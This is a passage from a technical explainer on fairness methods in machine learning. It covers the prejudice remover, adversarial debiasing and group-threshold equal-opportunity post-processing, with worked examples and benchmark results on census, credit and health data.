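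The gap falls steadily as η rises and is nearly closed at η = 30, but only because the model has almost stopped distinguishing high earners from low earners. The normalised mutual information between its predictions and the true labels is 0.046, compared with 0.267 for plain logistic regression. Accuracy is a poor guide here because only about 24% of the people in these records are high earners, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time.

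The two-model naive Bayes method was more accurate than the prejudice remover at η = 15, with a smaller gap and a prejudice index several thousand times smaller. It achieved this even though its starting point, ordinary naive Bayes, had the largest gap in the table. The penalty kept more accuracy only at low values of η, where it left most of the gap in place.

### A clean feature and a tainted one

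Kamishima and colleagues argued that their method had a different strength, which they illustrated with 20,000 artificial records. Each record had a clean feature, drawn at random regardless of group, and a tainted feature, equal to the clean one plus 1 in one group and minus 1 in the other. The label was positive if the two features summed to zero or more. Without the penalty, the model gave both features equal weight.

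With η = 150, the weight on the tainted feature was slightly smaller in size than the weight on the clean one, and Kamishima and colleagues concluded that the method tries to ignore features that depend on the protected attribute. The weights they report suggest that the model instead came to rely on clean information by using the group to undo the taint. In one group, the weights were 55.3 for the clean feature and −53.0 for the tainted one, so the two nearly cancel, and a separate constant for each group removes the remaining difference. The result is nearly the same rule for everyone, a positive decision if the clean feature exceeds about 0.25. Without the penalty, the cut-off was 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other.

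The naive Bayes method cannot make this distinction because it adjusts only the overall rates. In credit scoring, it would raise the scores of everyone in the disadvantaged group alike, whereas the penalty can take account of differences in their ability to repay. If nearly everyone in the group has the same ability to repay, the penalty can reduce the gap only by losing accuracy.

The results became unstable when η rose above 200. Ordinary logistic regression has a convex objective, shaped like a bowl, so a downhill search will reach its lowest point. The penalty makes the objective non-convex, so the search can get stuck in a local minimum that is not the lowest point. The 2012 paper lists this as a weakness, along with the method's inability to handle a protected attribute that is continuous or has many values.

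### Probabilities and decisions

*Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) examines why the competing naive Bayes method had done so well. Its main explanation is that the naive Bayes method adjusts the decisions people receive, while the prejudice remover adjusts probabilities.

Suppose a model gives every man a score of 60%, half the women 90% and the other half 30%. The average is 60% for both sexes, so the penalty is zero, but a 50% cut-off accepts all the men and only half the women. Kamishima and colleagues built an artificial population with the same problem, in which the label is independent of the group but a feature predicts it better in one group than in the other. With their figures and 35% positive labels in each group, a 50% cut-off accepts about 30% of one group and nobody in the other.

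The original penalty aims for a condition called model-based independence. This condition would produce equal selection rates if each decision were made at random with the probability that the model gives. Actual independence requires the group to be independent of the decisions that the classifier makes in practice. Models that also describe how the features are distributed, such as naive Bayes, can miss actual independence for a second reason, which is that their description may be wrong. Logistic regression avoids this second problem because the penalty averages over the people in the data.

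The repair replaces each probability in the penalty with the decision it leads to, 0 or 1. Because decisions change in jumps, the new penalty has no useful slope for an optimizer to follow. Kamishima and colleagues therefore switched to Powell's method, a search that doesn't need slopes, and said that computing time was the main thing to improve. They compared the versions on 15,696 Adult records and on the Dutch census data that Kamiran and Calders had used. They set η to 30 for the original penalty and 10,000 for the repaired one.

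| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap (points) | Adult: positive decisions | Dutch: accuracy | Dutch: gap (points) | Dutch: positive decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without sex | 86.2% | 17.2 | 18.5% | 81.9% | 17.1 | 42.2% |
| Original penalty | 81.4% | 5.6 | 5.0% | 79.0% | 16.1 | 32.0% |
| Repaired penalty | 82.8% | 0.8 | 24.1% | 71.6% | 0.1 | 63.5% |
| Two-model naive Bayes | 82.5% | 0.0 | 23.4% | 75.7% | −0.3 | 47.4% |

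On Adult, the repair improved accuracy and narrowed the gap. The original penalty had predicted a high income for only 5% of people, although 23.5% had one. Its high-income predictions were nearly always right, but it found only 21% of the high earners. With η above 100, it put everyone in the same class. On the Dutch data, the original penalty barely changed the gap. The repaired version closed it but lowered accuracy by ten points, and it gave the favourable outcome to 63.5% of people when only 47.6% had it in the data. The rival naive Bayes method closed the same gap with a smaller loss of accuracy.

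A value of η that suits one dataset may not suit another. On Adult, η = 30 gave 76.9% accuracy and a gap of 1 point in the 2012 paper, but 81.4% and 5.6 points in the later paper, which used a slightly different selection of records and features.

As in the tests of reweighing, accuracy here means agreement with labels that may be unfair. To avoid this problem, Kamishima and colleagues simulated data in which they knew the fair label. The fair label depended on 18 of 20 features, the group depended on the other two, and the observed label depended on all 20. Plain logistic regression matched 98.4% of the observed labels and 89.4% of the fair ones. The original penalty matched fewer of the observed labels, 92.8%, but more of the fair ones, 92.0%. The repaired version had a smaller gap than the original, 2.0 points compared with 3.3, but matched only 90.6% of the fair labels. The simulation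 assumes that fair labels are independent of the group, which critics of demographic parity dispute.

### The toolkit version

AIF360's version of the prejudice remover runs the research code from 2012. It writes the data to a text file, starts the old program, and reads the predictions back in. This version works only with logistic regression, so developers cannot add the penalty to their own models. The code handles one protected attribute at a time and divides people into an advantaged group and everyone else. It drops any other protected attributes from the features, so if a dataset lists both sex and race as protected, a model corrected for sex cannot use race.

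When Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the toolkits' own documentation, they could not find which definition of fairness AIF360's prejudice remover enforces or whether it can handle more than two groups. Their paper, *BiMi Sheets*, proposes standard information sheets for bias mitigation methods.

The default value of η is 1, while the 2012 paper reports results for 5, 15 and 30. Even η = 5 reduced the gap on Adult by less than five points. A value of 1 is likely to do little, because closing a gap as large as the ten applicants' 40 points would improve the prejudice index term of the objective by at most 0.086 per person. A small loss in fit can easily outweigh that gain, since a model that gives everyone a score of 50% has a negative log-likelihood of 0.69 per person. A benchmark that keeps the default therefore tests a much weaker method than the one in the paper, which affects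 the rankings discussed later.

### Later penalties on mutual information

Researchers now use the same penalty with neural networks. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared it with four other penalties, averaging ten runs for each. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the prejudice remover cut the demographic parity gap from 16.5 to 0.7 points, the lowest of the five, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.8%. The equal opportunity gap rose from 8.4 to 12.5 points, and three of the other penalties increased it more. Men and women differ in their share of high earners, so equalizing selection rates widens the gap in true positive rates. With race as the protected attribute, the prejudice remover reduced both gaps on Adult, and on COMPAS it did so with no loss of accuracy.

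The penalty that Liu and colleagues propose compares the full distribution of scores in each group, whereas the prejudice remover compares only the averages. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and then any cut-off selects the same share of each group. A zero penalty therefore rules out the example above, in which the groups had equal average scores but unequal decisions. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, the penalty reduced the equal opportunity gap by 73% and kept accuracy at 83.3%, though it left a demographic parity gap of 2.4 points.

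Other methods based on the prejudice remover keep mutual information but change what must be independent of the group. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer choose this quantity. Making the decision independent of the group gives demographic parity, doing so only among truly positive people gives equal opportunity, and making the decision's correctness independent of the group gives equal accuracy. When Monnier and colleagues penalised only differences in accuracy on Adult, some equal opportunity gaps grew.

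Their method also handles several attributes at once. On Adult, they combined sex, race and family relationship into eight groups, and a strong enough penalty brought the selection rates of all eight within 20 points of each other. That is a loose tolerance, since plain logistic regression in the 2012 experiment already had a gap of only 18.9 points between men and women. The equal opportunity version worked less well, especially for non-white groups, because it can learn only from people with positive labels, who are about a quarter of the data. In a test with photographs of celebrities, the method also worked when the model classified hair into three colours. The strongest penalty reduced the index by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%.

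Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, penalises dependence between prediction and group among people with the same true label, which corresponds to equalized odds. The calculation resembles the 2012 one but averages the predicted probabilities within each combination of group and label. Xu also rescales the accuracy and fairness terms so that neither dominates training, which makes η somewhat easier to choose. In tests on bank records, reducing the violation to a small level barely lowered predictive power, but removing the rest lowered it substantially.

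This kind of penalty is unreliable on small samples. According to Xu's formula, with two groups, two labels and two possible decisions, the estimate from a batch of n people is too high by about 1/n nats on average, or 0.01 nats for a batch of 100. With eight groups, the average error for the same batch is about 0.07 nats, almost as large as the index for the ten applicants. Monnier and colleagues therefore advise using large batches that include people from every group.

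Counting works because decisions, labels and groups take only a few values. It fails when a developer wants to remove the protected attribute from a language model's internal representation of a text, which consists of hundreds of continuous numbers. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) credits the 2012 paper with the idea of reducing mutual information but uses a different measure of dependence, partly because the number of examples needed for a reliable lower bound on mutual information grows exponentially with its value. Adversarial debiasing instead trains a second model to detect the dependence.

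## Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two models together. The predictor estimates the outcome, such as whether a person earns a high income, and the adversary estimates the person's group from the predictor's output. Training makes the predictor more accurate while pushing it towards outputs that don't help the adversary. If even the best possible adversary does no better than chance, the output contains no information about the group. The fairness toolkits use the version of the method from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018). In the paper's census experiment, the method nearly equalized the error rates of men and women and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. But training is unstable, and the output may still contain information about the group even when the adversary performs at chance.

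### What the adversary receives

Adversarial debiasing uses a trained model, the adversary, to estimate the dependence between predictions and groups, which the prejudice remover computes with a formula. The developer picks the fairness criterion by choosing the adversary's inputs.

For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's output, so it can do better than chance only if outputs differ between groups. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label. The adversary can learn from the labels alone that high earners are more often men, so the output helps only if it contains information about sex that the label does not. For equal opportunity, the adversary receives the output but trains only on people with positive labels.

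The output in each case is a score, not a yes-or-no decision, so that a gradient can be computed for training. The method works with any predictor trained with gradients, and both the outcome and the protected attribute can be continuous.

The adversary's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each person's actual group. Without useful information, the best it can do is to give each group its share of the population, and its loss then equals the entropy of the protected attribute, H(A). With the prediction, the best it can do is to give each group its true share among people with the same prediction. The resulting loss is the entropy that remains once the prediction is known:

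lowest possible loss = H(A | Ŷ) = H(A) − I(A; Ŷ)

The prejudice index measures I(A; Ŷ), the mutual information between group and prediction, so raising the loss of a perfect adversary is the same as lowering the index.

We can check this with the ten applicants. Half of them are women, so the adversary's loss at chance is 0.693. Suppose the classifier's decisions match the employer's labels. Four of the six accepted applicants are men, so the adversary does best by giving each accepted applicant a two-thirds probability of being a man, for an average loss of 0.637. Three of the four rejected applicants are women, so its lowest average loss on them is 0.562. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.637 + 0.4 × 0.562 = 0.607, which equals 0.693 minus the prejudice index of 0.086.

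Under equalized odds, the adversary would have a loss of 0.607 using the labels alone. The classifier's decisions are identical to the labels, so they cannot lower that loss, and the classifier already satisfies equalized odds.

An imperfect adversary has a higher loss than a perfect one, so it understates the dependence. On a small dataset, an adversary can instead overstate it. No man among the ten applicants has the same score as any woman, so an adversary that memorised the scores would reach a loss of zero.

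### The update rule

At each step, the adversary's weights move to reduce its own loss, L_A. The predictor's weights move in the direction opposite to this expression:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

L_P is the predictor's loss, and ∇ is the gradient, which lists how fast a loss rises as each of the predictor's weights increases. The middle term is the part of the prediction gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, called its projection. α sets the strength of the last term.

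If a predictor has two weights, a prediction gradient of (3, 2), an adversary's gradient of (1, 0) and α = 1, the projection is (3, 0). The table shows how a small step changes each loss, per unit of step size, when the update rule omits some of its terms.

| Rule | Expression | Change in predictor's loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gradient only | (3, 2) | −13 | −3 |
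| No projection term | (2, 2) | −10 | −2 |
| No α term | (0, 2) | −4 | 0 |
| Adversary's term only | (−1, 0) | +3 | +1 |
| All three terms | (−1, 2) | −1 | +1 |

Without the projection term, a step that improves the predictor can also lower the adversary's loss. Without the α term, nothing pushes the adversary's loss up, and Zhang and colleagues expect the predictor to end up lowering it even with the projection, because each step uses a random batch of examples and the gradients are noisy. The prediction gradient keeps the predictor useful, because with only the adversary's term, the predictor would do equally well by giving everyone the same score.

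The projection removes the component of the prediction gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, even when following that component would have increased the adversary's loss. If the prediction gradient were (−3, 2), the full expression would still be (−1, 2).

Many later methods use a gradient reversal layer instead. This layer passes values to the adversary unchanged and multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ during backpropagation. This gives the same update rule without the projection term and with λ in place of α, so an update to the predictor can still lower the adversary's loss.

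### What the propositions guarantee

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the adversary ends up doing no better with the predictor's output than without it. The proof relies on the fact that the predictor could always be given weights that produce the same output for everyone, and the adversary could always be given weights that ignore the output. If training has converged, neither change would help the model being changed, which is possible only if the output gives the adversary no advantage.

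Two further propositions connect this result to the fairness criteria. If an optimal adversary's loss equals H(A), the entropy of the group, then the output is independent of the group, which is demographic parity. If an optimal adversary also receives the true label and its loss equals the entropy of the group given the label, the predictor satisfies equalized odds. Both follow from the formula for the lowest possible loss, since any remaining dependence would let the adversary do better. A linear adversary can rule out only linear dependence.

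The first proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks break these assumptions, but say proofs of this kind require them. The proof also assumes that both models converge, which they describe as hard to achieve in theory and in practice. The propositions do not guarantee accuracy either, because a predictor that gives everyone the same score meets their fairness conditions.

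Later theory has the same limitation. *FairITR* (2026), a method for recommending medical treatments, comes with a proof that its recommendations are independent of the protected attribute at the global optimum of training, but the proof does not show that training reaches that optimum.

### The census experiment

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data in which each example has a group, 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement that is on average one unit higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression gave the measurement and the group a weight of 0.7 each. With an adversary for demographic parity, the weights became 0.6 and −0.6, so the model subtracted the group's advantage from the measurement. It could make this correction only because it had the group as an input.

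"Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning" tests the method on the Adult dataset, with equalized odds between men and women as the goal. The predictor is a logistic regression with sex among its features. The adversary is also very simple, but it can multiply the predictor's log-odds by a learned number. Multiplying by 10 turns a score of 60% into 98% and a score of 30% into almost zero, so the adversary can respond to decisions as well as to probabilities. The original prejudice remover can't do this, so it can miss unequal decisions when average scores are equal.

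The table compares the predictor trained without and with the adversary on 16,281 test records.

| | Women, without | Women, with | Men, without | Men, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners predicted high | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| High earners predicted low | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Low earners predicted high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Low earners predicted low | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
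| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Selection rate | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap in false negative rates fell from 8.2 points to 1.1, and the gap in false positive rates from 6.7 points to 0.5. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant, but the test data included only 590 high-earning women, so the significance test could easily have missed a difference of three or four points in false negative rates.

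With debiasing, the predictor correctly identified only two more high-earning women (327 instead of 325). The error rates converged because it correctly identified 222 fewer high-earning men and wrongly classed 193 more women as high earners. These changes also brought the selection rates closer together, but the demographic parity gap was still 10 points because equalized odds does not require equal selection rates.

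### Unstable training

The first attempts on Adult got stuck in local minima, and the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues solved this by increasing α to √t at step t and shrinking the step size in proportion to 1/t, so that the product of the two fell towards zero and training could converge. They still called the method "often touchy", because it diverged quickly with the wrong settings.

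The toolkit Fairlearn includes its own version, which supports demographic parity and equalized odds. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* guide lists the ways in which training fails, such as mode collapse, where the predictor learns to put nearly everyone in one class. In one of the guide's examples, a first attempt at demographic parity on Adult produced a model that predicted a low income for 97.9% of women and 48.5% of men. This gap of 49 points is more than twice the gap in the labels.

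A tuned version, with a rising α, a shrinking step size and a rule for stopping early, cut the gap to 12.7 points at 80.1% accuracy. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* page uses nearly the same procedure and reports a gap of 3.3 points at 80.6% accuracy. In that run, the share of people assigned to one of the two classes was 60%, 5% and 9% at the first three checks, which were only 50 training steps apart. Both accuracies are modest, since predicting a low income for everyone in this dataset gives about 76%.

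Small datasets make the results even less predictable. Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, used gradient reversal on 768 patient records, with three age groups. In their main test, the method raised the true positive rate for patients over 50 from 55.6% to 77.8%, but the gap between the highest and lowest age-group rates grew from 10.0 to 21.5 percentage points. The test data included only nine diabetic patients over 50, so the improvement for that group came from two people.

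Over five random splits of the data, the gap fell in three, rose in one and stayed the same in one. The average gap fell from 32.8 to 30.3 points, but the standard deviation was more than 27 points. Yata and colleagues conclude that a single split is not enough to judge fairness. They also acknowledge that they chose λ on the test data and compared a neural network with a logistic regression, so the differences may not all be due to the adversary.

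### The toolkit version

The original AIF360 code trains a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units. This network replaces the developer's model, so the fairest comparison is with the same network trained without the adversary, which the code can also do.

The toolkit's documentation describes an adversary that determines the protected attribute "from the predictions", but in the code the adversary also receives the true labels, as it did when Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the Adult dataset. The toolkit's version therefore aims at equalized odds, so a benchmark that ranks methods by the demographic parity gap does not measure what it is designed to achieve.

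The code also differs from the 2018 paper by calculating the projection separately for each of the network's four sets of weights. The adjusted pieces of the prediction gradient are each neutral for the adversary, so their sum is too, but this method discards more of the gradient than the formula requires.

The larger difference is that α stays at 0.1. Under the √t schedule, α reaches 10 at step 100 and would reach about 113 by the end of the default 50 passes through Adult's 32,561 training records. The newer AIF360 version still defaults to 0.1 but switches to the paper's schedule if the developer sets α to "None". It can also handle several protected attributes at once by treating every combination of their values as a group.

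In *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) used the toolkit to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from mild cognitive impairment in 757 people. Because the method is sensitive to its random starting point, they trained it from 100 of them and kept the model with the best mix of performance and fairness. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each diagnosis, was 88.9%, compared with 85.2% to 88.3% for four ordinary models. Its demographic parity gap was 0.1 points. The best of 100 runs is a poor guide to what one run would achieve. There was also little bias to remove, since the ordinary logistic regression had a gap of only 1.7 points.

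### Information that survives training

Many researchers apply the adversary to a hidden layer of the predictor instead of its output. The hidden layer holds a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the input. If the representation contains no information about the group, no decision based on it can depend on the group.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes demographic information from a network's representations. They trained networks to classify tweets as positive or negative, alongside an adversary trained to predict the tweet author's race, which the researchers had inferred from dialect. They then froze each network and trained a new model, the attacker, to predict race from the network's representations. The attacker had the same design and training data as the adversary.

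At one point in training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance, but the attacker was right 56.0% of the time. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker was right 59.7% of the time. The table shows the results for balanced data and for data in which 80% of one race's tweets were positive and 80% of the other's were negative.

| | Balanced: tweet accuracy | Balanced: attacker | Unbalanced: tweet accuracy | Unbalanced: attacker |
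|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 67.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| One adversary | 64.7% | 56.0% | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| Five adversaries | 63.8% | 54.8% | 71.5% | 58.6% |

The adversary removed only some of the information about group membership. An attacker that predicts the group correctly 56% of the time on balanced groups assigns a given label to the two groups at rates that differ by 12 percentage points. A hiring rule built on the same representation could therefore have a demographic parity gap at least that large.

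Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. With λ at 5, the network classified tweets no better than chance, and with ten adversaries it did not learn the task at all. On the unbalanced data, larger adversaries removed less information than the standard one. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out simple memorisation as the cause, because attackers also succeeded on the data used for adversarial training. They suspected rare words, which are strongly tied to one group but appear too seldom in training for the adversary to affect them much.

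Elazar later co-wrote *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which questioned part of this evidence. The paper repeated the experiments in which networks detected whether a tweet mentioned another user. The attacker performed poorly on new tweets from the same source and on text from other sources, so it had relied on quirks of one sample. This weakens the claim that such networks store a general signal of the author's demographics. The adversary's own score is still unreliable, because the adversary had missed patterns that an identical model could find in the same data.

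*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) distinguishes leakage in the hidden layer from leakage in the output. When the language model was frozen, adversarial training barely reduced hidden-layer leakage but substantially reduced output leakage, though both stayed well above chance. Output leakage matters more if the only concern is the model's own decisions, and it is the only kind the 2018 method covers. Hidden-layer leakage matters when someone reuses the representation for another task. The paper recommends training the language model itself with the adversary. It also trains several adversaries with a penalty that makes them learn different things, because without the penalty they learn much the same thing.

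### Text, images and health records

The 2018 paper also applied the method to completing analogies, such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?", with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Before debiasing, the nearest answers included "nurse", "nanny" and "maid". Afterwards "nurse" still came first, followed by "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". These examples don't measure how much bias the method removed overall.

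Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022) tested adversarial debiasing on translation in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*. They used the same update rule to adapt T5, a language model from Google, and estimated the gender content of each sentence from ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she". The original model translated sentences about men better than sentences about women. Debiasing reduced this gap from 18.8 to 2.7 points in French and from 27.5 to 2.4 in German. Translation quality, scored by overlap with human translations, fell slightly in French and rose in German. However, the German model's advantage on sentences that match stereotypes over those that defy them, such as sentences about female doctors, grew from 1.5 to 7.3 points.

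The balance of the training data also affects the results. When Han and colleagues tested adversarial training on tweets, it continued to perform well as the link between dialect and mood varied, if happy and sad tweets were equally common. When 90% of the tweets were happy, its fairness depended on the strength of that link.

Recent work on images mostly uses gradient reversal on the hidden layer. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a network that outlines objects in pictures, with an adversary that predicts gender. The adversary's learning rate is five times the network's, which helps it keep up as the representation changes. *Stride-Net* (2026) adds a similar adversary to a model that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) compares a new method with established ones, including adversarial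 debiasing.

*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) keeps the adversary's influence at zero for the first five passes through the data, so that the network learns the diagnosis first. It also raises the objection, which applies to all medical uses, that adversarial training discourages the network from using any information about the group, whether it is a misleading shortcut or a real sign of disease. Age, for example, is both a protected attribute and a risk factor for diabetes. In the diabetes experiment of Yata and colleagues, the model detected 64.8% of diabetic patients without the adversary's influence and about 58% with λ at 0.3 or more.

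## Equality of opportunity through group thresholds

Reweighing, the prejudice remover and adversarial debiasing change how a model learns. Hardt and colleagues proposed leaving the model as it is and changing how a decision maker uses its output. "Equality of opportunity" refers both to the criterion of equal true positive rates across groups and to the post-processing method that enforces it, usually by giving each group its own score cut-off.

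The same step can enforce equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. Benchmark papers usually test this stricter version, which AIF360 implements. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, also uses it. Equal opportunity needs one fixed cut-off per group, and in another study of credit scores it kept most of the lender's profit. Equalized odds generally requires deciding some cases at random, and in that study it reduced the lender's profit by almost three times as much.

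### Derived predictors

Hardt and colleagues call a decision rule a derived predictor if it uses only the model's output, the person's group and, where necessary, a random draw. To build the rule, an organisation needs only summary counts from labelled data, showing how many people in each group have each score and how many of them have positive labels. It can therefore apply the step to a score it has bought from someone else. Hardt and colleagues add that the step could work with differential privacy, a technique that hides any one person's contribution to a set of statistics.

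Even a poor rule can meet the criterion. For example, a rule that rejects everyone gives every group a true positive rate of zero. The procedure therefore selects the derived predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the criterion, and the developer decides how much each kind of mistake adds to the loss.

Equality of opportunity depends on reliable labels. Hardt and colleagues accept that labels can be unreliable or biased and call for experts in the field to examine them, but they point out that all supervised learning needs good labels. The problem is more serious here because biased labels can also make an unfair classifier satisfy the criterion.

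### Flipping yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the model gives only a yes or a no. A derived predictor then has two settings for each group g. Let p be the probability that a person with a yes keeps it, and q the probability that a person with a no gets a yes instead. The new rates are:

new true positive rate of g = p × TPR of g + q × (1 − TPR of g)

new false positive rate of g = p × FPR of g + q × (1 − FPR of g)

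With two groups, there are four probabilities to choose. The new rates and the expected loss are all linear in these probabilities, so finding the best values is a linear program, which software can solve exactly. Equal opportunity requires the new true positive rates to match across the groups, and equalized odds also requires the new false positive rates to match.

With a cut-off of 80, the classifier for the ten applicants makes two mistakes, rejecting M4 and F3, so the true positive rate is 3/4 for men and 1/2 for women. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best solution under equalized odds is to keep each accepted man with probability 2/3 and leave the decisions for women unchanged. Both true positive rates are then 1/2, but the expected number of mistakes rises to three, because on average one accepted man is now rejected at random and no more women are accepted.

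Another solution satisfies equal opportunity with three expected mistakes. It leaves the decisions for men unchanged and gives each of the four rejected women a 50% chance of a job. This raises the women's true positive rate to 3/4, but it also raises their false positive rate from zero to 1/2, because three of the four have negative labels.

Both solutions are wasteful because a yes-or-no decision contains so little information. F3 has a score of 76 and F1 has a score of 2, but the program has to treat them alike. Kamiran and Calders had already worked out the price of such random flips when the goal is demographic parity:

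expected loss of accuracy = (2 × accuracy − 1) × smaller group's share of people × reduction in the gap

For a classifier with 85% accuracy and two groups of equal size, closing 10 points of the gap by randomly flipping decisions lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. Using a separate score cut-off for each group loses less accuracy at first, because it changes decisions about borderline people, and those changes are often improvements. On the Adult data, score-based rules did considerably better than random flips for all three classifiers tested.

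### Cut-offs from ROC curves

An ROC curve plots a score's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cut-off moves. Hardt and colleagues draw one curve for each group. Raising a group's cut-off moves the group along its curve, from accepting everyone to accepting no one.

Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, and each group has one cut-off to adjust. If the ROC curves are continuous, each group has a cut-off that reaches any target rate between 0 and 1, so there is no need to randomize between cut-offs. The expected loss is a convex function of the target rate, so a ternary search can find the best target. Each step compares the loss at two targets that split the range into thirds, then discards the outer third that cannot contain the minimum.

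The table shows three ways to equalize the true positive rates of the ten applicants, starting from the shared cut-off of 80. An applicant passes with a score at or above the cut-off.

| Men's cut-off | Women's cut-off | True positive rate | Change from the shared cut-off | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 80 | 1/2 | M2 loses his job | 3 |
| 80 | 76 or 80, by coin flip | 3/4 | F3 has a 50% chance of a job | 1.5 |
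| 69 | 76 | 1 | M4 and F3 get jobs | 0 |

The last row is clearly best, and it gives the same decisions as a shared cut-off of 50. The middle row needs a coin flip only because just two women have positive labels, so a fixed cut-off can give them a true positive rate of 0, 1/2 or 1 but not 3/4. In a large population, the possible rates are very close together.

Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. With one fixed cut-off per group, this is possible only where the groups' ROC curves cross, which may be only at the useless end points where the rule accepts everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow random cut-offs. Choosing at random between two cut-offs reaches any point on the straight line between their positions on the curve, and mixing in decisions that do not depend on the score reaches the points below that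 line.

Suppose that at a false positive rate of 20% the true positive rate is 80% in one group and 60% in the other. To bring the first group down to 60%, the decision maker can ignore the score for a random third of its members and accept 20% of them by lot. The false positive rate stays at 20%, and the true positive rate becomes 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%. At any false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that equalized odds can achieve is thus that of whichever group the score predicts worst. *Post-processing Algorithms*, a chapter in an online textbook, notes that randomization artificially lowers performance for the best-off group.

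### Who pays for the coin flips

Fairlearn implements this method as ThresholdOptimizer, and its guide gives an example using real hospital data, where a model predicts whether patients with diabetes will be readmitted. To equalize true positive rates for men and women, ThresholdOptimizer sets the cut-off for women at 0.110 with probability 0.63 and at 0.096 with probability 0.37. A woman whose score falls between the two has a 37% chance of being flagged. Randomness affects very few men, because the higher of their two cut-offs applies 99.7% of the time.

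When the goal is equalized odds across racial groups, the rule randomizes decisions for a much larger share of patients. It ignores the scores of a randomly chosen 44.5% of Asian patients and flags each of them with probability 0.51. The share of patients whose scores are ignored is 31.1% for Hispanic patients, 10.7% for African American patients and 7.1% for white patients.

Fairlearn's guide warns that such randomness is unacceptable in some settings. It also describes the result as "leveling down", meaning the better-off group does worse and the worse-off group gains nothing in absolute terms.

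Hardt and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. Without a constraint, a lender has little reason to learn how to assess a small group, and the creditworthy people in it go without loans. Equal opportunity makes the lender accept more people from a badly predicted group, including more who will default, and the lender can reduce the resulting losses by collecting better data. Equalized odds strengthens the incentive, because poor predictions for one group limit the decisions for all groups. Hardt and colleagues recommend the procedure only when better features and more data are no longer available.

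These two positions are in some tension, since an incentive to collect better data does little good where no better data is available. In their own credit study, equalized odds also made it slightly harder for creditworthy people in every group to get a loan, so the lender does not bear the whole burden.

### The credit-score study

The study uses 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. The favourable label means the person did not default. A default is a debt left unpaid for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. The protected attribute is race, recorded as Asian, white, Hispanic or black.

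Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best loans. At that score, 18% of people default on some account, although the risk on any single new loan is about 2%. Hardt and colleagues imagine a lender who breaks even at an 18% default rate, so lending to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as rejecting someone who would have repaid. They compute this lender's most profitable decisions under five rules.

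| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The cut-off | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of non-defaulters who get loans | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters who get loans | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The share of all people who get loans | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity reduces profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity. Among people who would not default, black people have a much harder time getting loans than white or Asian people under the first two rules. Demographic parity reverses this. The cut-offs for equal opportunity lie between those extremes.

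The large difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds arises because the score is more accurate for some groups than for others. The score is most accurate for white people, who are the majority. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that accuracy to avoid lending to white defaulters, but equalized odds does not, because white defaulters would then be less likely to get loans than defaulters in other groups.

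These percentages depend on the setup. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account, rather than on the new loan, because the higher default rate shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly. They also calculated the profit from published score distributions rather than from actual lending, in which applicants might respond to the new cut-offs.

### How close the result comes to the best possible rule

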